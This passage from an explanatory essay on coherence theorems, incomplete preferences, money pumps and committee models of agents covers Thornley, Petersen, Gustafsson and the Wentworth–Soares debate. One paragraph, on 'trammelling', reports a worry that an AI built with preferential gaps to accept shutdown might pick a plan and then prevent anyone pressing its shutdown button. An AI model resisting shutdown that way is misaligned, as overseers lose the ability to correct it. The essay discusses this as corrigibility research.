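Another reader imagined a building with two prize rooms, A and B, and two entrances. A visitor who enters by the front door goes to room A, and one who enters by the side door goes to room B, although either door leads to both rooms. If the final state is just the room, this policy is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. But if the final state also records which door the visitor used, there are four final states instead of two. The policy can then be optimal without any ties, because room A can be better than room B for a visitor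 who used the front door and worse for one who used the side door.

In general, the theorem can reveal an inconsistency only where different paths lead to the same choice. A third reader pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that if the agent always starts in the same place and there is only one path to each final state, any path is optimal for an agent that wants the state at the end of it.

At any level of detail a real agent can use, many paths lead to the same state of the world. For example, someone who only cares what a historical record says in 2050 could do as they liked for years and then forge the record. If forgery is impossible, caring about the record in 2050 amounts to caring about what happens before then. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the world in 2050 would reveal even whether someone had used their little finger today. A wish never to use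 that finger would then be a wish about the exact positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050, but no real agent can observe or plan for such details.

Caring about what happens along the way is often reasonable. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at the end might not show whether they succeeded, since records can disappear. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Someone who wants to get out of debt may also want to do it honourably. We can't exclude such preferences just to make the theory testable.

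The theorem replaces the choice of a resource with a choice about which final states count as the same. Wentworth says that we need only a notion of what is far away in space and time, which is a weaker assumption than a list of resources. One reader objected that, with a strange enough way of describing distant events, any system brings about the outcomes that the description favours. The reader is right that whether something is an optimiser depends on the description, but if we fix the description before looking at the behaviour, the agent can fail to bring about those outcomes. With people, we can also ask which differences matter to them.

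### How many goals fit

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They agree that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the outcomes are histories. So they take the probability that a policy is optimal, or nearly optimal, for a randomly chosen reward function, and divide it by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing every action at random.

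For example, suppose there are three rooms, and an agent in any of them can stay or go to either of the others. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. If we give each room a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward and stay there. There are three such policies, one for each room. Each has a 1/3 chance of being best and a 1/27 chance of being picked at random, so it scores the ratio of the two, which is 9. Always staying put, like the rock, is best only if all three rewards are equal. The chance of that is zero, so this policy scores 0.

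This still depends on what we reward. If we reward moves instead of rooms, staying put can be best, for instance when every move between rooms is unpleasant. Staying put then scores above 0. Xu and Rivera also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves, because an agent with one usually has to plan ahead. Placing all value on the final state has a similar effect.

To test the idea, they generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions each, found optimal policies for half of them and chose policies at random for the rest. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state less often. The method worked less well in worlds with less structure, where the optimal policies for different reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies. In a more complex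 taxi-driving game, tests of whether the classifiers recognised intuitively coherent behaviour were inconclusive.

### How many patterns form an order

Even without lotteries or resources, only a small fraction of the possible patterns of choice are consistent when there are many options. Suppose an agent chooses one option from every pair, with no ties. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2 to the power of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 patterns of choice. An ordinal utility function fits only the patterns that follow a ranking of the options, and there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 of those.

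| Options | Pairs | Ways to choose | Ways that form an order | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 3 in 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 1 in 8.5 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

With three options, only two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices fail, and these are the circles in each direction. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish that chose among three males, uses 6 in 8 as the proportion expected to pass by chance. A single fish that passes is weak evidence of a consistent ranking, because a fish choosing at random would pass three times out of four. With ten options, random choices would almost never pass.

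The count assumes that an option is the same outcome in every pair. If "onion when the alternative was pineapple" and "onion when the alternative was mushroom" are different outcomes, no outcome appears in more than one pair. All 35 trillion patterns are then consistent, so Shah's objection applies again.

The proportions also don't predict how often real agents are consistent, because real agents don't choose by tossing coins. A diner who likes strong flavours, for example, will tend to choose in a consistent order. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, analyses of many human and animal choices have found relatively few violations of transitivity. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their choices ranked all ten strains.

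The worm study also explains why a perfect order is not enough to show that an animal maximises utility in the economist's sense. Choices between pairs of different things involve no amounts, so they don't show whether the animal prefers more to less. A diner could rank onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom in every pair, yet prefer one slice of onion to two. The researchers therefore varied the amounts of food as well as the kinds, tested the worms' choices with GARP, the test for lists of purchases, and found them consistent.

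## Agents with gaps in their preferences

The diner with circular preferences has no utility function because those preferences conflict. An agent can also lack a utility function because it leaves some options unranked. Such an agent can still avoid every dominated strategy, so avoiding dominated strategies does not guarantee that an agent has a utility function.

### The egg and the album

In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. They would rather have the egg with a dollar than the egg alone, but adding the dollar doesn't settle their choice. So they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album rather than being indifferent.

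No utility function fits this pattern. The egg and the album would need the same utility, since the person prefers neither to the other. The egg with the dollar would need a higher utility than the egg alone, and therefore higher than the album. But the person doesn't prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that gaps would make no practical difference without this insensitivity to small changes. If we took an agent that satisfies all the axioms and relabelled its ties as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit.

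Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that gaps can be reasonable. They imagine someone who has time to save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims only. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer doesn't settle whom to save. Gaps can also occur in trivial choices. If someone is torn between a picnic and bowling, a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic doesn't have to settle the choice.

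The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that "the completeness axiom is perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote Aumann and give the example of a patient choosing between 20 more years at 70% quality of life and 15 more years at 90%. Counting quality-adjusted life years favours the longer life, 14 to 13.5, but the patient may not accept that way of trading length against quality.

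Karni and Vierø also describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, who asked people to choose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes but different chances of winning. Participants could also choose a half-and-half mixture of the bet and the lottery. Someone with complete preferences who obeys independence would be willing to choose the mixture only if they found the bet and the lottery equally good, which can be true of at most one lottery in the series. Someone who liked mixtures for their own sake would pay a little to keep one. About half the participants chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay for it, as we would expect of people with gaps in their preferences.

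### A range of exchange rates

A set of utility functions can represent an agent with gaps. For example, Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a choice between three combinations of salary and holiday. Suppose Erin receives these offers and thinks a day off is worth at least $1,000 and at most $4,000, but cannot be more exact. We can score each offer at both rates, in thousands of dollars:

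| Offer | Day off worth $1,000 | Day off worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High pay: $200,000 and 5 days off | 205 | 220 |
| Long holidays: $100,000 and 55 days off | 155 | 320 |
| Compromise: $160,000 and 35 days off | 195 | 300 |
| Coin toss between high pay and long holidays | 180 | 270 |

Each column is a utility function, and Erin prefers one option to another only if it scores higher in both columns. The two columns rank every pair of the three offers in opposite orders, so she has no preference among them. An extra $1,000 of salary adds only 1 to each score, too little to give her a preference. It would take a raise of $100,000 to make her prefer high pay to long holidays. But she does prefer the compromise to the coin toss, because it has a higher expected utility in both columns.

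Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004) that the set of functions is unique only in a limited sense. We could add a function that values a day off at $2,000 without changing Erin's preferences, because it agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. Her two functions therefore represent every rate between theirs as well.

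Beliefs can have gaps too, as with the bookmaker who buys a ticket at 40 cents and sells it at 50. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) uses a set of functions, each combining probabilities and values, to represent an agent who is unsure about both. If the agent's preferences are complete, the set contains only one function.

### A money pump that forces nothing

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson analyses it in detail. Suppose Erin has the high-pay offer. Her employer will let her swap it for the long-holiday offer, and then swap that for the high-pay offer with $1,000 less salary. She knows about both swaps in advance. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with her original offer minus $1,000.

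The first swap makes sense only if a day off is worth at least $2,000, and the second only if it is worth at most $1,980. Each rate is within Erin's range, but no single rate explains both swaps. She has made the same mistake as the person who bought an hour for $20 and sold an equally useful one for $10.

Bales and colleagues describe a version that can go on indefinitely. An agent has no preference between A and B, but would pay ten cents to improve B slightly. It swaps A for B, pays for the improvement, swaps the improved B for A, and starts again.

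The circular diner had a reason to pay for the swap, strictly preferring pineapple to mushroom, but Erin has no such reason to accept either offer. She can stop after the first swap and keep the long holidays, which she doesn't rank below what she started with. Gustafsson calls a pump of this kind non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up only exchanging one thing for another.

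Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, a policy that removes even the risk of a loss. Under this policy, once Erin has turned down high pay, she will not accept the same offer with $1,000 less. The policy also stops the repeating pump, because after paying ten cents the agent would return to A with less money than it had when it gave A up.

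Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent would then have to choose some option Q over an option P, despite preferring P, because P is worse than an option X that it turned down earlier. By transitivity, Q is also worse than X. So turning down X led only to worse options, and an agent that knew what was coming would have taken X. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can predict what it would do later. If the agent lacks this foresight, we can blame its losses on that rather than on its preferences.

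### Does the past matter?

Gustafsson thinks that even a non-forcing pump counts against preference gaps. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because Erin loses $1,000 for nothing. But she makes the two choices separately, so if her beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the choices must be irrational. If neither choice is irrational for someone with her preferences, her preferences must be irrational.

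Thornley's policy gives Erin a reason to refuse the second swap, but it makes her choice depend on her history. A colleague with the same preferences who started with long holidays could accept the swap that Erin has to refuse, even though both have the same options left. This is a real problem for anyone who believes that rational choice depends only on what is still available. It matters less for Thornley's purpose, which is to predict how capable agents will behave, because a capable agent has good reason to adopt a policy that prevents losses and never conflicts with its preferences.

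Gustafsson also has a money pump meant to force the agent to take every step. It relies on principles of precaution, under which, roughly, an agent should avoid a situation where it could make itself worse off but not better off. These principles are unconvincing when the agent controls what it does in that situation, because it can enter and then choose well. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. The dispute also affects the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

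Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that is similar to Thornley's policy. At each step, the agent considers whole plans and rules out any that it likes less than another available plan. It may follow any remaining plan, unless it prefers an acceptable plan that was available earlier. In Erin's case, accepting both swaps is worse than keeping high pay, so she can plan only to keep high pay or to stop at long holidays.

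Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule avoid both the losses that their preferences would force on them and those that their preferences would merely allow. They also never miss a sure gain. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. The proof covers agents that choose a new plan at every step and agents that reason backwards from the last choice. When outcomes are uncertain, the result for agents that replan at every step requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

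In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Petersen replies that they assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves a default option only for something it prefers. An agent that plans further ahead can avoid dominated strategies.

### Do the gaps close?

A remaining worry is that such a rule gradually fills in the agent's preferences, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. After the first swap, Erin always refuses the lower salary, just as she would if she preferred long holidays to it. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

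In a comment on the proof, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent acts as if it had complete preferences. Wentworth is thinking of Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that are willing to be shut down. If such a system first picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might then prevent anyone from pressing it.

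This is a good objection if we care only about what the agent does after it has picked a plan. An observer who watches a single journey cannot tell the mule from one that prefers hay. But the agent still has no utility function. If we put the mule back at the start, it may go to the water instead, even if we add a handful of hay to the bale. If the mule had a utility function that ranked the two equally, the extra hay would make it choose the bale.

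Petersen's argument about the mule assumes that the agent knows about its later choices. If unexpected choices involve no new options, the rule still leaves the agent as free as before. New options can restrict it, because it should not take something worse than an option it passed up earlier. But suppose the options fall into groups, such as amounts of hay and amounts of water, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Petersen shows that the agent can then always choose arbitrarily among a set of options that includes at least one from each group. The mule comes to accept only the largest bale or the fullest bucket, but it never has to rank one against the other.

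### Two boxes and a dollar

Lotteries create a harder problem, because two plausible ways of comparing them can conflict. In a puzzle from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains one item and which contains another. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the items are the egg and the album, the possibilities are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
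| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

You have a gap between the egg and the album that a dollar doesn't close. Do you have to take the right-hand box?

One argument for taking the right-hand box depends only on the chances of each prize. Both boxes give you a 50% chance of the egg and a 50% chance of the album, and the right-hand box adds a dollar. This argument uses the principle of stochastic dominance, which requires you to prefer one lottery to another if the first offers prizes you like better with the same chances. Representing your preferences with a set of utility functions leads to the same answer, because every function in the set gives the right-hand box a higher expected utility.

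The opposing argument starts from the two possible results of the toss. If the coin landed heads, you don't prefer the album and a dollar to the egg, and if it landed tails, you don't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album. You therefore know that you would have no preference if you looked inside, so it seems you may take either box now. Bales and colleagues defend this conclusion with a principle they call Competitiveness, which allows any choice whose result is no worse than the alternatives however the world turns out.

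Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitude we would have if we knew more. Suppose one lottery gives you the egg on heads and the egg with a dollar on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the lotteries before the toss, even though you would certainly not be indifferent between their results once you knew how the coin had landed.

Another argument for the right-hand box is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and there is no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues show that counting reasons separately can go wrong. In their example, a charity tosses a coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both boxes. If heads puts the casual voucher in the left-hand box, someone who most wants casual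 clothes and one suit should take that box, because only it can contain both. Yet counting reasons separately favours the right-hand box, since both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar. The example defeats the argument from separate reasons, but not stochastic dominance, which compares whole prizes.

Francis and Gustafsson offer a more direct argument for the right-hand box. Applied to the egg and the album, it uses an empty box as a third prize and three equally likely states:

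| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| 3 | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| 4 | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Each lottery gives the same outcome as the next in one state, and the two lotteries swap "nothing" with the egg or the album in the other two states. You can compare getting either item with getting nothing, so you should not care in which of two equally likely states you get the item. If we can ignore states in which two lotteries agree, you should be indifferent between each lottery and the next, and by transitivity between lotteries 1 and 4. These agree in state 3, so you should also be indifferent between getting the egg in state 1 and the album in state 2, and getting the album in state 1 and the egg in state 2.

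Swapping the egg and the album between the two results of a coin toss therefore makes no difference. We can turn the left-hand box into the right-hand one by making this swap and then adding a dollar to both results, which is an improvement. To resist this strong argument for the right-hand box, a defender of Competitiveness has to give up transitivity, stop ignoring states in which lotteries agree, or care about which side of a coin brings a prize even when the prizes are easy to compare.

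### Marbles and matchsticks

Accepting stochastic dominance does not solve every problem with gaps. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and likes both. She has a gap between keeping what she has and each of two trades: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Should she prefer a coin toss between these trades to what she has?

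On average, the coin toss gains her one marble and one matchstick, but she will actually get one of two trades, and she doesn't want either more than what she already has. Lederman states the principle behind this worry as Negative Dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Anyone with complete preferences who maximises expected utility always satisfies it.

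Independence leads to the opposite answer. Suppose Mira values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and doesn't mind risk. She is then indifferent between keeping what she has and a coin toss that wins or loses her four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a fair four-sided die for these results:

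| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | Lose 4 matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles |
| 3 | Gain 4 marbles | Gain 4 marbles |
| 4 | Lose 4 marbles | Lose 4 marbles, gain 4 matchsticks |

Mira prefers the improved game to the original, so she also prefers it to what she has. In the improved game, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on average if she rolls a 2 or 3. If she rolls a 1 or 4, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on average. By independence, the improved game is exactly as good as the coin toss between the two trades. Mira should therefore prefer the coin toss to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

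Mira's case differs from Hare's puzzle, where swapping the results for heads and tails gives a lottery that is better whichever way the coin lands. Swapping Mira's two trades changes nothing, because she still prefers neither of them to what she has. Someone who takes the right-hand box can therefore still accept Negative Dominance.

Lederman also uses Mira to criticise the reasoning that permits the left-hand box. Suppose that in one game she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. On average, she gains nothing from the matchstick game and one marble from the marble game, so she should prefer the marble game. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she has no preference between the two games' results, so Competitiveness allows her to choose the matchstick game.

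Any agent represented by a set of utility functions satisfies independence, and so can violate Negative Dominance. Erin does, because she prefers the compromise to a coin toss between high pay and long holidays, but doesn't prefer it to either outcome of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson consider this reasonable, since the compromise gives her $10,000 more and five more days off than the coin toss does on average. They object that Negative Dominance treats overall rankings as important in themselves, when what matters is the money and the holidays.

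Lederman's alternative theory keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. But Lederman has doubts about both approaches and considers a third, that rational preferences must be complete. The same puzzle arises for what is good for a person if achievement and happiness replace matchsticks and marbles, and if some pairs of lives are not equally good even though neither is better.

Erin's preference is easy to defend, because the compromise is better than the coin toss at every rate she considers reasonable. The defence is weaker when the gap doesn't come from uncertainty about a rate. Someone who cannot choose between their mother and their father may not have a range of exchange rates between them, in which case a set of utility functions may describe their preferences among lotteries as more definite than they are.

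## Markets and committees that refuse sure gains

A trader can be safe from every money pump and still do badly by refusing good offers. Suppose someone who values both mushrooms and peppers won't trade a mushroom for a pepper or a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both offers would have left them with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers, so they have passed up a sure gain. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes immunity to money pumps as a less demanding goal than choosing an undominated strategy.

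To have a utility function over resources, an agent must avoid sure losses and take sure gains. Suppose a trader answers each offer separately, buying a mushroom for *b* peppers or less and selling one for *s* peppers or more. If *b* is higher than *s*, a customer can sell the trader a mushroom for *b* peppers, buy it back for *s* and keep the difference. If *b* is lower than *s*, the trader refuses to buy at a price just above *b* and to sell at a price just below *s*, although doing both would earn it almost *s* − *b* peppers. The trader avoids both mistakes only when *b* equals *s*, and that price is then its exchange rate. The bookmaker who buys tickets at 40 cents and sells them at 50 avoids sure losses, but misses a sure gain of 6 cents by turning away one customer selling at 42 cents and another buying at 48.

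### Peppers and mushrooms

Wentworth and another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, have debated whether groups of capable agents pass up sure gains. One of their examples is a market with two members, Alice and Bob, each of whom rejects any trade that would make them worse off. An outsider makes the market two offers:

| Offer | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | Loses 1 pepper | Gains 2 mushrooms |
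| Second | Gains 3 peppers | Loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both together | Gains 2 peppers | No change |

Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second, so the market misses out on two free peppers. But nobody can drain its resources through a series of trades, because every trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

Soares replied that if Alice and Bob were smart, they would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. If they can compensate each other for consenting, both can gain from just one of the offers. Suppose they have already traded until a mushroom is worth *p* peppers to both. For small trades, the first offer is worth 2*p* − 1 peppers to the pair and the second is worth 3 − 2*p*. These values add up to 2, so at least one is positive, and whoever gains from that offer can compensate the other. The market refuses both offers only if its members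 can't compensate each other.

A market's answer to an offer also depends on who owns what. Suppose Alice prefers peppers and scores a basket by multiplying the *square* of the number of peppers by the number of mushrooms. Bob prefers mushrooms and squares the number of mushrooms instead. Here are two ways to divide 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms so that they have no reason to trade with each other:

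| | Alice | Bob | Value of a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is richer | 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers |
| Bob is richer | 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers |

If an outsider offers to swap a pepper for a mushroom in either direction, the market trades a mushroom for a pepper when Alice is richer and a pepper for a mushroom when Bob is richer. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function over total peppers and mushrooms fits both trades.

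In economics, a representative agent is a single agent who stands in for a whole population. Gorman showed in 1953 that a population's purchases depend only on its total income if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way (Jackson and Yariv, 2018, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*). Alice puts two thirds of her wealth into peppers and Bob only one third, so moving wealth between them changes market demand.

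Jackson and Yariv also prove that when people consume separately, a representative agent can have the same type of utility function as they do only if utility is linear in the amount consumed. This rules out diminishing returns, and so most of the utility functions that economists use. But the theorem doesn't rule out a group having some other type of utility function. For example, a couple who share all their money could maximise the sum of their utilities. If one is more cautious than the other, the couple will be bolder when more money is at stake, even if neither person's own attitude to risk changes in this way.

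Soares argued that totals are the wrong outcomes to use, since a market can reasonably treat a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob. If an outcome specifies who owns what, the two rows of the table are different outcomes, and the market's choices no longer conflict. But the market still has a gap between the rows, because Alice would block a move from the first to the second and Bob would block the reverse.

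### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth generalised this idea in *Why Subagents?* (2019). For example, a two-member committee might change its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, whatever else is on the pizza. They will agree to add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, but they will never agree to swap one for the other, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

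According to Wentworth, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without circles, as long as there are finitely many options. We can build one by appointing a member for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y, so do all the members. If it has a gap between X and Y, some members rank X higher and others rank Y higher, so some member vetoes a swap in either direction. Usually a much smaller committee is enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences. It is one for a complete ranking and two for the pizza committee. Erin, who was unsure how much a day off is worth, also needs only two members, one for each end of her range.

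Wentworth treats preferences that depend on the past in the same way. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can split New York into two outcomes, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller cannot move from one to the other, and so has no preference between them. In a market, the distribution of wealth corresponds to the traveller's previous city.

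Wentworth argued for the model on the grounds that evolution and competition eliminate systems that throw away resources, but there is no particular reason they would eliminate systems whose choices depend on their past. He suggested that people, too, behave more like committees than like single maximisers. This is plausible as a description of behaviour, but the construction can represent any agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee, so being able to model an agent this way is not evidence that it has separate parts.

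### A contract with a coin toss

Soares later persuaded Wentworth that committee members would agree to fill the gaps. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The committee would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

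Whether both would sign depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will receive one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer has a 20% chance of being anchovy. If they have anchovy, it has an 80% chance of being pepperoni. Otherwise the offer is cheese, which they refuse. The simple contract would then make David worse off, because he would lose anchovy much more often than he would gain it.

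Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto for certain, while David tosses two coins and gives up his only if both land heads. The chance of gaining anchovy is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the chance of losing it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, which is also 10%. The overall chance of anchovy stays at 50%, and a 10% chance of mushroom becomes a 10% chance of pepperoni:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
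|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give them up | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| David tosses coins | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, provided that the relevant offers have some chance of arriving. We adjust the two probabilities so that the chance of C stays the same and some of the chance of A shifts to B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this pattern are unstable, and that an agent without it has a utility function.

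One reader doubted that randomising removes the gaps. In our example, David keeps his veto three times out of four. When he does, if the pair start with mushroom and are offered first anchovy and then pepperoni, they get stuck at anchovy. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to improve on the original preferences, not be the best one, to show that keeping them was a dominated strategy. This answers the doubt if a best contract exists, which Wentworth and Lorell ensure by assuming that the set of possible contracts includes its limits. But it doesn't establish which contract the members will choose, or whether they will agree on one.

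The contract also has to be binding. It improves David's prospects before the toss, but if both coins land heads and the pair swap anchovy for pepperoni, he is worse off than if he had kept his veto, and he would want it back.

### Vetoes without contracts

Without a binding contract, two members can each have a reason to keep a veto that harms them both. Suppose a couple have asked a travel agent to surprise them with a holiday. There is an even chance that the agent has booked the beach and will offer to change it to the mountains with a free dinner, and an even chance that the agent has booked the mountains and will offer the beach with a free dinner. Ana wants the beach and Max wants the mountains. Each gives their favourite a utility of 10 and the other place 0, and the dinner adds 1. Before they learn what the agent has booked, each decides whether to veto a switch away from their favourite:

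| | Max accepts | Max vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | Ana 6, Max 6 | Ana 0.5, Max 10.5 |
| Ana vetoes | Ana 10.5, Max 0.5 | Ana 5, Max 5 |

Whatever Max does, Ana does better by vetoing, and the same is true of Max. So both veto and get 5, when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off.

Accepting has the same structure as taking the right-hand box in the puzzle about the egg and the album, because the chances of beach and mountains stay the same and the dinner is extra. Francis and Gustafsson's argument for stochastic dominance therefore implies that a single agent with a gap between the two holidays should accept. A couple may not accept, because one of them loses by the switch whichever holiday has been booked.

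People can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to face similar choices repeatedly with no known last one, if they are so alike that each can expect the other to choose the same way, or if they can check each other's reasoning in advance. A committee of similar members should therefore have fewer gaps than a committee of strangers. The parts of a single person may cooperate even more easily. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* treats a person at different times as a series of players, and notes that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

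An agent that fills gaps in its preferences one at a time, without checking how the new preferences fit together, may create a cycle and become vulnerable to money pumps. It may also regret the new preferences. One reader imagined a man who, before having children, is indifferent among the children he might have. If he made that indifference permanent, he would later be willing to trade his actual children for others in return for a small reward.

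Negative Dominance, the principle that Mira's coin toss violated, is a reason to refuse some randomised deals. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) applies it to a toss between gaining four apples for two oranges and gaining four oranges for two apples. But the principle is much less convincing for a committee. Suppose one member wants only apples and the other wants only oranges, and each wants as many as possible on average. The toss gives each member an average gain of one piece of the fruit they want, so a committee that followed the principle would have to refuse a deal that both members want.

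### Planning instead of signing

Thornley, like Petersen, objects that the pizza committee gets stuck only because it looks one step ahead. If the committee knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it can follow a rule like Petersen's and reject any plan it likes less than another. It then won't keep the mushroom pizza, because both members prefer pepperoni, but it can still have a gap between anchovy and pepperoni.

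This is a good answer for a single agent with gaps, but it is less satisfactory for a committee of two people, because the rule also allows them to stop at anchovy, which John likes less than mushroom. John has no reason to agree to the first swap without a contract in which David promises to agree to the second.

Wentworth replied that agents rarely know in advance which offers they will get. Thornley answered that they can treat a future offer as a lottery. Suppose John and David have mushroom, are offered anchovy, and think there is a probability *q* that they can later swap it for pepperoni. If they plan to make that swap, John's expected utility from accepting is 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, compared with 2 from keeping the mushroom. David's is 3 − *q*, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. Both therefore want to accept when *q* is above ½. When *q* is below ½,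 they disagree, and refusing is not a mistake because John does better in expectation by keeping the mushroom.

An agent that doesn't foresee an offer may miss a gain without knowing it, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that something else, such as evolution or a designer, could change them beforehand. Thornley accepts that this is possible but shows that completing the preferences does not always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved B. An agent that always chooses A misses an improvement half the time, and so does one that tosses a coin. Filling the gap can reduce these misses only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

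### The cost of agreement

Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who think that most real markets have no representative agent, "why aren't you rich yet?" If a market's members are passing up gains, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share. One answer is that arranging them may cost more than they are worth, since lawyers and negotiations are expensive and people have reasons to hide what they want. Alice, for instance, may exaggerate how much she minds losing a pepper so that Bob will pay her more. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem can be unavoidable. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. Wentworth also objected to Soares that a body's organs will not negotiate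 side deals over energy. Soares conceded that many existing systems miss sure gains, but expected sufficiently capable agents to find a way to take them.

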